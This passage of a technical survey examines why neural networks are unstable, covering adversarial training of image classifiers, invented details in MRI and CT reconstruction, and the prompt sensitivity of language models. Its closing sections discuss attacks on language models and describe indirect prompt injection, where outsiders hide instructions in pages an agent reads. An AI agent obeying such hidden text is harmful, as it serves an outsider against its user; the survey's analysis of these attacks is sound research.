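where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ remains. Worse images raise both $B$ and $E$.

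They used the formula to choose better network sizes. At the compute budget of the 2023 record, the best choice under the formula was a much smaller network trained on more images. A network with 79 million parameters then reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy, beating the record network, which had 267 million. They used the same approach with a larger budget for their best model.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The study's best model used slightly more than $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends to almost a billion times as much computation as the data cover. It also assumes that the kind of network and training stay the same. A transformer has already passed the study's best score, and a different method could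 have a different ceiling.

Their test with people gives independent evidence of a limit. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified these altered images and then the originals. Assuming people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%.

Some of the altered images no longer showed the labelled object. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and called an image valid if at least two of the four judges, or one confident person, gave the original label. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the human judges chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

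People would have made some of these errors without the attack. On the 2,629 images, they were about 64% accurate after the attack and roughly 25 points better before it, so they would have misread nearly 300 of the originals. That accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. But the attack targeted the network, and an attacker who could target people in the same way might fool them more often, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how robust people are.

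Even so, faulty labels explain only part of the network's failures, and most are still cases of instability. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

### The price in accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss can be unavoidable, using an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label is 1 or $-1$. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and equals its negative otherwise. Each weak feature equals the label times a small number $\eta$, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

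With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, their average alone predicts the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn each weak feature's average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. An attacked input with label 1 then looks exactly like a normal input with label $-1$ whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the second kind right must get the first kind wrong. It follows that a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

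$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. Using only the strong feature gives 95% for both.

Yang and colleagues replied that, because real image classes are well separated, the loss must come from current training methods. The human test weakens this reply a little, because some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures made people see another class even though the measured distances between classes were several times the attack size. Separation between the collected images therefore does not guarantee that every small change preserves the label. But people lost only a few points of accuracy this way, so class overlap can't explain most of what networks lose.

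Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with conventional ones of the same architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. For $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 4.0 points lower. Many of the robust models also trained on extra data that the conventional ones did not have, so these figures may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

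The loss of clean accuracy is not fixed, however. In the record table, clean and robust accuracy rose together. The 2025 transformer is more accurate on unaltered images than the leaderboard's conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%), though the transformer is also larger and was trained on more images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* reports that more training examples reduced both clean and robust error in an adversarially trained transformer.

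Engineers can also adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy directly. The TRADES loss adds a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for any difference between the outputs on the original and altered image. In one of Wu and colleagues' transformers, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy by 0.86 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.09 points. Raising $\beta$ further lowered both.

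### Overfitting, generated images and compute

During robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps improving on the training images but falls on new ones. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* attributes a similar problem on ImageNet to oscillations in the loss.

Generated images are the most effective known remedy. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack:

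| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The image generators behind these results learned from the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, so they added no new photographs. The shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues studied cannot be the whole explanation. The original 50,000 pictures evidently contained enough information for much better robustness, but adversarial training on those pictures alone failed to extract it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this interpretation. Using the generator's internal features as an additional training signal improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, beyond the benefit of the generated images.

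Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it attacks every image before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, reduced the total computation by 8% to 25% by training conventionally at first and adding attacks later, with robustness as good or better. A one-step attack saves more, but only if engineers can prevent the network from learning to resist that attack and no others.

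### Changes outside the training set

Adversarial training requires stability only within one perturbation set. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms. Robust accuracy also falls as the changes get larger. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. At 32/255 the attack can change every pixel value by an eighth of its range, so some labels probably no longer fit the images.

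A network can also be stable under kinds of changes it wasn't trained on. On the RobustBench list for blur, noise and other common corruptions, a network trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks of size up to 0.5 has 88.23% accuracy, and 95.74% on unaltered images. Two smaller networks trained with methods intended for corruptions score 86.60% and 85.04%.

### Optimiser and architecture in robust training

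Many networks can fit the training data under a worst-case loss, and implicit bias still determines which one training finds. Tsilivis and colleagues showed this for linear classifiers on data that some linear classifier can separate under every allowed perturbation. Adversarial training by gradient descent with very small steps approaches the classifier with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that gives every perturbed training point a score of at least 1. Coordinate descent, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient, approaches the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

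The two solutions can differ greatly in how well their robustness carries over to new data. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the bounds on robust error contain a term proportional to

$$\epsilon\|w^*\|_1\ \text{ for the } \ell_1 \text{ solution},\qquad \epsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^*\|_2\ \text{ for the } \ell_2 \text{ solution},$$

where $w^*$ is the correct classifier. Suppose that only 4 of 512 coordinates matter and each has weight 1. The first term is then $4\epsilon$ and the second about $45\epsilon$, so gradient descent may need far more data. If all 512 coordinates matter equally, the terms are the same. Without an attack, $\epsilon=0$ and both terms vanish, which is why a bias that does no harm in ordinary training can become costly in robust training.

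Changing the architecture can correct the mismatch even if the new architecture represents the same functions. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and ran gradient descent on $u$ and $v$. A small $\ell_2$ norm for $u$ and $v$ corresponds to a small $\ell_1$ norm for $w$, so gradient descent now favours solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm rather than a small $\ell_2$ norm.

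In one simulation where every coordinate mattered, the three methods generalised about equally well without attacks, but under attack, with few training examples, their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 points. The bounds predicted similar performance in that case, so they are an incomplete guide to which method will do better.

The effect also appeared in neural networks, but its direction varied. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under changes of up to 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. On new images, sign descent was 4.11 points better and avoided robust overfitting. With convolutional networks, gradient descent was better, especially for larger attacks and smaller training sets. Engineers therefore can't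 choose the right optimiser from the perturbation set alone.

### Large training steps

Most proofs about implicit bias assume that gradient descent takes tiny steps, but engineers use large ones. Feng and Paudice showed in November 2026 that, in adversarial training of linear classifiers, gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the same robust solution as with tiny steps, provided that a linear classifier can separate the data under attack.

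In their two-point example, the direction of $w$ converges slowly to its limit, $(1,0)$. The distance between them eventually shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and this expression is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. The slow convergence does little harm here, because at a distance of 0.15 the smallest input margin is already about 0.47 out of a possible 0.50.

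Feng and Paudice also found that adversarial training can be much harder to speed up than ordinary training. In ordinary training, a suitable large step size can reduce the loss to roughly $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps. For adversarial training, they construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The dataset is a single example with a large first coordinate and a huge number of tiny ones that the attacker can reverse. The weights on the tiny coordinates keep overshooting zero, and these errors together outweigh the progress on the first coordinate.

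The construction is very different from ordinary data. With an attack size of 1 and only 65 steps, it needs about 286 million coordinates, 1,900 times as many values as a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph. It rules out a general guarantee of fast training but does not show that image classifiers have the problem.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also compared how the two kinds of training affect sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and stays near that value. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then gradually fell in all four architectures they tested. Random perturbations of the images did not have this effect. But a flatter loss does not necessarily make a classifier more stable. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, sharpness-aware training hardly improved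 robustness to attacks of 5/255 or more.

### What the new objective changes

Adversarial training greatly improves stability on CIFAR-10 even without a change of architecture, so CIFAR-10 is evidently unlike Bastounis and colleagues' striped problem. On RobustBench, the conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 fails on every image at 8/255. A network of the same depth and width, trained adversarially with 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. A network of that size could therefore be far more stable with about two points less clean accuracy, but conventional training did not produce one.

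Some of the instability moves to other norms, larger changes and new images, but much of it disappears. If a model's robust accuracy drops 23.5 points from 65% under a less familiar attack, it still classifies over 40% of the attacked images correctly. A conventional network classifies almost none correctly, even when the changes are of the standard size.

The new objective is still an average over a finite set of training examples, so it does not determine how the network behaves around any other image. That depends partly on the optimiser, the architecture and the supply of generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network still failed under attack on about 20% of the valid images in their test, compared with an estimated 4% for people.

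## Evidence from medical and scientific image reconstruction

With photographs, researchers have to estimate how much of a network's instability comes from the task. In image reconstruction they can often calculate it, because they know how the scanner turns an object into measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records the spatial frequencies that make up an image, while a computed tomography (CT) scanner records how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many lines. Both fit the equation

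$$y=Ax+e,$$

where $x$ is the image, $A$ is a known matrix, $e$ is noise and $y$ is the list of measurements. The task is to recover $x$ from $y$. A full MRI scan would take several hours, as Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, point out, so clinics record only some of the frequencies and let software work out the rest.

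The kernel of $A$ is the set of all image details $z$ with $Az=0$. Adding such a detail changes the image but not the measurements. The kernel can be very large. In a knee-scan experiment in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020), networks recovered 102,400 pixels from 17,178 measurements, so at least 85,222 independent patterns had no effect on the measurements.

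### Two images with nearly the same measurements

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the scanner records $y_1=x_1+x_2$ and $y_2=0.01\,(x_1-x_2)$. The uniform image $(1,1)$ gives the measurements $(2,0)$, and the image $(2,0)$, which has one bright pixel, gives the measurements $(2,0.02)$. The images are 1.41 apart, but their measurements are only 0.02 apart. A method that recovers both images exactly must therefore magnify the difference between their measurements about 71 times.

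The general argument takes one line. If a method $\Psi$ recovers two images $x$ and $x'$ with an error of at most $\eta$ each, its two outputs are at least $\|x-x'\|-2\eta$ apart. For any $\epsilon$ no smaller than the distance between $Ax$ and $Ax'$, some change of length at most $\epsilon$ therefore gets magnified by at least

$$\frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\epsilon}.$$

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives this lower bound, which applies to every reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a network. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the magnification in the example is still at least 61. A method that returns the average, $(1.5,0.5)$, for both images is stable, but its error is 0.71 on each.

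The same argument explains invented details, which researchers call hallucinations. Noise of 0.02 in $y_2$ makes the uniform image's measurements identical to the other image's, so the accurate method shows a bright spot that isn't there. Noise of $-0.02$ in the other image's measurements makes the method miss a real spot. Checking the result against the measurements does not reveal either error, because the false image matches them perfectly.

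A stable method can also hallucinate. One that always returns the bright spot is stable, but it is wrong whenever the image is uniform. In the journal version, *The Troublesome Kernel*, Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method that reconstructs one image too well can wrongly transfer details from it to another. They add that standard training may encourage both instability and hallucination. In the example, a loss computed on noiseless measurements rewards a network for recovering both images, however much magnification that takes.

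Classical methods limit the problem by assuming more about the image. Total-variation (TV) minimisation, for example, selects the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels from all those that match the measurements to within the noise. If real images have few edges and the measurements suit such images, the theory guarantees an error of at most a constant times the noise. So for these images a large kernel does not rule out stable and accurate reconstruction.

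### Six networks under test

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which appeared in a journal in 2020, tested whether networks achieve this stability. For a network $f$ and an image $x$, they used gradient steps to search for a change $r$ that makes

$$\tfrac12\|f(Ax+Ar)-f(Ax)\|^2-\tfrac\lambda2\|r\|^2$$

as large as possible, where $\lambda$ penalises large changes. They also added small symbols and letters to images to see whether the networks would reproduce them, and they varied the number of measurements. A dash means that they describe no result.

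| Network | Scan and amount measured | Tiny changes | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | severe artefacts | recovered | not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe artefacts | recovered | better |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | severe artefacts | partly lost | no improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | badly blurred | worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | milder but clear artefacts | – | worse |
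| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | lost | worse |

The smallest change that Antun and colleagues made to a heart scan was invisible, but the image that the neural network Deep MRI reconstructed from it contained false features that a doctor could not easily dismiss. Classical sparse methods gave good images from the same altered measurements. The researchers concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods.

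Of the two tests, only the one with tiny changes measures instability. The other adds a symbol to the image, and a network that loses the symbol reacts too little to its input. Ell 50, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost every symbol, while Deep MRI reproduced symbols it had never seen. Networks that did very well on one test tended to do badly on the other. The lower bound makes this conflict likely, since telling similar images apart can require a strong reaction to small differences in the measurements.

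The harm from extra measurements has a different cause. These networks learn to correct the artefacts in a rough first reconstruction, and changing the amount of data changes those artefacts. Clinics that vary the amount of data might therefore need a separate network for each amount.

Antun and colleagues designed the tiny changes to damage the networks, then tried the same changes on the classical methods. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the classical methods would perform in the worst case, when the changes are designed to damage them.

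### The reply from Genzel and colleagues

Genzel and colleagues searched for the worst noise for each method separately, including TV minimisation. They did this by writing out the steps of the TV algorithm so that they could compute gradients through it. They trained more than 25 networks on five problems:

| Images or signals | Measurements | Values to recover | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
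| Piecewise constant signals | 100 | 256 | 200,000 |
| MNIST digits | 300 | 784 | 60,000 |
| Artificial ellipses, MRI | 10,941 | 65,536 | 25,000 |
| Artificial ellipses, CT | 21,780 | 65,536 | 25,000 |
| Knee scans, MRI | 17,178 | 102,400 | about 17,000 |

On every problem Genzel and colleagues tested, some network withstood the worst noise they could find at least as well as total variation (TV) minimisation did. In the ellipse experiments, the networks' errors remained almost invisible when the noise was up to 3% of the magnitude of the MRI measurements, or 1% for CT. At 8%, false ellipses appeared in the MRI images. TV minimisation produced the same ellipses from the same measurements, so the noise had put evidence for them into the data.

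None of these networks had a special defence, but nearly all had trained on measurements with random noise added. When Genzel and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images of digits without that noise, its error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, while the same design trained with noise showed no such jump. They compare noiseless training to an "inverse crime", which means testing a method on data so clean that an unstable method looks perfect. Real training sets often have this fault too, because engineers make the incomplete measurements by deleting part of the full scan that also supplies the correct image.

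The effect of the noise is easiest to see for a linear reconstruction $By$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each measurement adds exactly

$$\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2$$

to the average squared error. The sum is at least the square of the largest factor by which $B$ magnifies any change, so training now penalises magnification. In the two-pixel example, suppose both images are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The best reconstruction is then a weighted average of the two images, and it magnifies changes at most 18 times instead of 71. The price is an error of 0.53 on the uniform image even when its measurements happen to be exact.

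Training with noise works much better for image reconstruction than it did for classification in Sutton and colleagues' experiments, where it barely reduced susceptibility to attack. Genzel and colleagues suggest that classifiers are more vulnerable because their answers change abruptly at a decision boundary, whereas a reconstruction can vary smoothly. They trained a classifier to read digits from reconstructed images, and slightly altered measurements fooled it whether the images came from a network or from TV minimisation.

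Training with noise may not always be enough to make a network stable. AUTOMAP was also trained on noisy measurements, yet Antun and colleagues found it severely unstable. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) suggests a theoretical limit as well. It argues that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is large, but that high accuracy appears out of reach when the noise is very small.

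### Classical methods under their own attacks

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four methods on ten knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, U-Net and VarNet. The third was a classical method that favours images with few large wavelet coefficients, and the fourth fitted an untrained network to each scan separately. Each method was vulnerable to small changes designed for it. Changes designed for either the classical method or U-Net damaged that method significantly but had only a mild effect on the other.

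These results are compatible with those of Antun and colleagues, but they remove much of the support for the claim that classical methods are more stable in practice. They don't rank the methods by stability, because the search may find the worst change for one method and miss it for another. Darestani and colleagues also found that all four methods lost similar amounts of accuracy on scans from a different source, since even a classical method has settings that engineers tune on particular data. The classical method did worse than the trained networks at reconstructing small signs of disease in real scans.

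The choice of measurements also affects stability. Genzel and colleagues tested a pattern that samples frequencies along parallel lines instead of lines through the centre. It collected more data (about 23% of the full scan, compared with 17%), but both TV minimisation and a trained network became more sensitive to attack. With parallel lines, some ordinary image features lie closer to the kernel. Part of the instability therefore comes from how the scan samples the image, and engineers can reduce it without changing the network.

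### Networks unrolled from an algorithm

Many reconstruction algorithms repeatedly correct the image to fit the measurements and then clean it up. Unrolling turns a fixed number of these repetitions into the layers of a network and replaces the clean-up step with a trained one. In tests by Genzel and colleagues, an unrolled network was generally more accurate and robust than a network that only cleaned up an initial reconstruction.

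A network that copies the form of a stable algorithm can still be unstable, because its trained steps can magnify small changes. Buğday and colleagues attacked VarNet, an unrolled network of this kind, and U-Net, which is not unrolled. They searched for tiny changes to the measurements that would add a short white line to the middle of the reconstruction and leave the rest unchanged. The table gives their average results, converted from decibels to typical changes per pixel as a share of the peak brightness. The input picture is the plain inverse Fourier transform of the measurements.

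| Network and scans | Change in input picture | Change in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 0.30% | 3.8% |
| U-Net, brain | 0.08% | 5.0% |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 0.29% | 2.6% |
| VarNet, brain | 0.10% | 0.8% |

VarNet magnified the changes by a factor of 8 or 9, and U-Net by a factor of 12 to 61. Standard measures of image quality could not reliably detect the false details. Buğday and colleagues did not attack a classical method, and they used pretrained networks. If those networks were trained without added noise, as is usual, the results do not contradict those of Genzel and colleagues.

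A stronger remedy is to build networks that keep a classical algorithm's proven guarantees as well as its structure. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, who showed that no algorithm can compute sufficiently accurate networks for some inverse problems, also designed FIRENETs for problems where this is possible. The layers of a FIRENET carry out the steps of a sparse-recovery algorithm that restarts at intervals, and the number of layers grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. FIRENETs are provably stable, so depth and ReLU-style layers do not by themselves cause instability in reconstruction. But their accuracy guarantee, like that of the classical methods, requires the images to be nearly sparse, and they avoid instability partly because they are not trained as freely as ordinary networks.

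Other unrolled networks aim to stay accurate when the scanner or patient group changes. *UEPS* (2026) reports that one such network substantially outperformed existing methods on ten data sets unlike its training data. That is useful in a hospital, but the tests did not cover the small input changes that cause the largest errors.

### Invented details and diffusion models

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, calculated how far any method can avoid inventing details. They consider all the realistic images that could have produced the same measurements, allowing for noise. In the two-pixel example, if noise can reach 0.015, the measurements $(2,0.01)$ could come from either image. A method that returns one realistic image will be wrong whenever the other is the true one.

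They prove that a method that returns realistic images consistent with the measurements cannot invent a detail larger than the greatest distance between two such images. If the method also gives nearly identical answers for the same measurements, it must invent details of up to about half that distance for some image and some noise. The same is true of a method whose answers change little with noise. Adding noise in training can therefore cure instability without preventing hallucination. The theorem does not apply to a method that returns a blurred average, because the average is not a realistic image, but doctors may find it less useful.

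The limit depends only on the images, the measurements and the noise, so better training cannot remove it, but taking more measurements or measuring different frequencies can. Iagaru and colleagues estimate the distance by searching a collection of images for pairs that could share the same measurements. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a small estimate does not guarantee safety.

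Diffusion models are now a leading approach to reconstruction. Each time the model removes some noise, the software adjusts the image to fit the scan. In the comparisons shown in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a diffusion method reproduced fine detail in MRI scans better than a TV method. Diffusion models are still subject to the limit on invented details, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Magnetic Resonance Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes them as sensitive to shifts in the data.

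These models can produce several different images from one scan, and a region that varies between them may be unreliable. Iagaru and colleagues caution that this check can fail if the model's images differ from the real distribution, because the model may then repeat the same false detail with high confidence.

*Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) tested a diffusion model on incomplete scans of newborns, made by deleting data from full scans. Human readers reported that the model rarely removed structures but added slight ones in a small percentage of cases. The study did not compare diagnoses.

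Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning program for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated brain scan sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, some of these artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations confirmed the absence of lesions. The accelerated scans collected less data than the standard ones, so the comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of the missing measurements.

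## Evidence from language models in use

Instability is harder to define for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because no equation determines whether two requests are equivalent. With a scanner, engineers know exactly how a body is turned into measurements. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, with cross-entropy as the loss. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to practice tasks and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

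### Which arguments carry over

The argument about the loss carries over best to language models. Pretraining averages a loss over a finite collection of texts, and reinforcement learning averages a score over a finite collection of tasks. Neither normally measures whether two wordings of a question get the same answer. Ordinary text expresses the same facts in many ways, which works a little like data augmentation. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier studies that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when users phrase an instruction in a valid way not seen in training.

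The theorems about gradient descent and network size apply less well to language models, even though these models are very large and learn by gradient descent. Vardi and colleagues' theorem describes a network long after it has fitted every training example. Developers typically go through most of the pretraining text only once or a few times, so the model never fits all of it. Bubeck and Sellke's law covers only models that fit their data more closely than the noise level, so it may not apply to pretraining either. Later training that repeats a small set of examples comes closer to meeting the conditions of both results.

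The biggest difference between images and text is that a pixel can change by as little as 1/255 of its range, while a word can only be replaced by another word. The network turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, and a typo that readers barely notice can replace one common token with several unusual ones. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) therefore measures how far seven kinds of change to a prompt (the text given to the model) move the internal state of 11 models. In two model families, the smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt and the larger ones to changes in the first half.

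For text, then, the perturbation set has to be a list of changes that people judge harmless. If each of 20 words in a question can be replaced by either of two synonyms, the question has $3^{20}$ versions, or about 3.5 billion. Researchers usually test a handful, so their tests are closer to adding random noise than to searching for the worst case.

Language models also have no fixed set of labels, and many different answers can be right. Most studies avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions or sums, which have a single correct answer. Models often generate words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt does not.

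### Harmless changes to a question

Early models were very sensitive to wording and format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews a comparison in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored as low as 9.38% with its worst prompt, and the gap between its best and worst prompts reached 45.48 points. The 7-billion-parameter version varied slightly less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which reordering the premises of a logical argument lowered accuracy by over 30%.

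In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They added typos and odd spacing, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and had another model paraphrase the questions. A model judged samples of every kind of change, and people checked the riskiest kinds. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

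The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
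| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Larger models tend to lose less, but not consistently. The larger Llama 3.1 model lost half as much from padding as the smaller one, but only a quarter less from typos. In the Qwen family, the middle model was the most fragile. GPT-5 lost about as much from typos as the smallest models did, though it might have done better with more reasoning. The small losses from paraphrasing may be misleading, because paraphrases written by a model tend to use standard language that other models handle easily.

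These losses are far smaller than those of image classifiers under attack, but averages hide many changed answers. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correctness into two parts. If a model answers a share $p_i$ of the versions of question $i$ correctly, and $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The last term comes from changes within a question. It made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

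Two randomly chosen versions of a question differ in correctness with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. For a model with 80% average accuracy, the total variance is 0.16, so a share of one half means that 16% of questions change between right and wrong from one version to another. Many of these changes cancel out in the average accuracy. The figure is an upper limit because each prompt ran only once and some of the variation may come from random sampling.

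A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Small differences between models on such tests are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Newer and stronger models

Golsefid tested four models on 100 primary-school maths problems, expanded into 4,473 tests through increasingly severe changes. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed well despite rewording, typos and new formats. GPT-4o mini failed when the problem came with irrelevant or unnecessary text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. All four failed when the prompt also contained instructions that conflicted with the task.

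But the standard for failure was lenient. A model failed only when its accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level, so one that usually scores 95% could drop to 76% and still pass. The conflicting instructions are also doubtful evidence of instability, because the right answer is not obvious when the same message contains a problem and an order to ignore it.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found a similar result for strong models. It compared models' judgements about cause and effect under eight conditions, which varied the content, the amount of irrelevant text and the style of prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements hardly changed, while those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied much more when it answered directly.

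Rewording the prompt still has large effects on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of models' answers to a creative prompt. The average score of Mistral Large 4, a recent model, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the original prompt and five rewordings. The model gave only ten answers to each reworded prompt, so chance may explain part of the range, and lower novelty does not make an answer wrong. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) also concludes that sensitivity has changed form but not disappeared. Newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but their behaviour can still vary with the requested output format or the available tools.

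### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out what a garbled question means, but the benefit can be small. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy rose, but its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Garbling the questions also made the reasoning worse. In the cause-and-effect test, however, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several other models much more consistent.

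Longer reasoning has helped more against deliberate attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with more time to reason, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models benefit too, but that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust when outsiders could see the intermediate steps. One reason could be that every step is another chance to go wrong. If each step had an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

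The robustness gained from extra reasoning seems to depend on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain this. The paper proposes that reasoning works better when the attacked inputs resemble the training data. If so, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but cannot replace it.

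Irrelevant text can make longer reasoning a disadvantage. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reasoned for longer and got more answers wrong as the irrelevant text became more similar to the question. Making that text longer did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models were probably using it as if it were relevant. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with irrelevant text in questions about pictures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason generally mention irrelevant details more often than the models they were built from, and that wrong answers contain more of these mentions. These comparisons do not prove that the extra steps cause the errors, since confusing questions could cause both.

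### Instructions hidden in documents

Many language models now work as agents that read email, browse the web or run software for a user. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a page that the agent will read. The user's request stays the same, so the right action does too. An agent that obeys the hidden text is therefore unstable in much the same sense as an image classifier, except that the perturbation can be any text an outsider can write, whatever its length.

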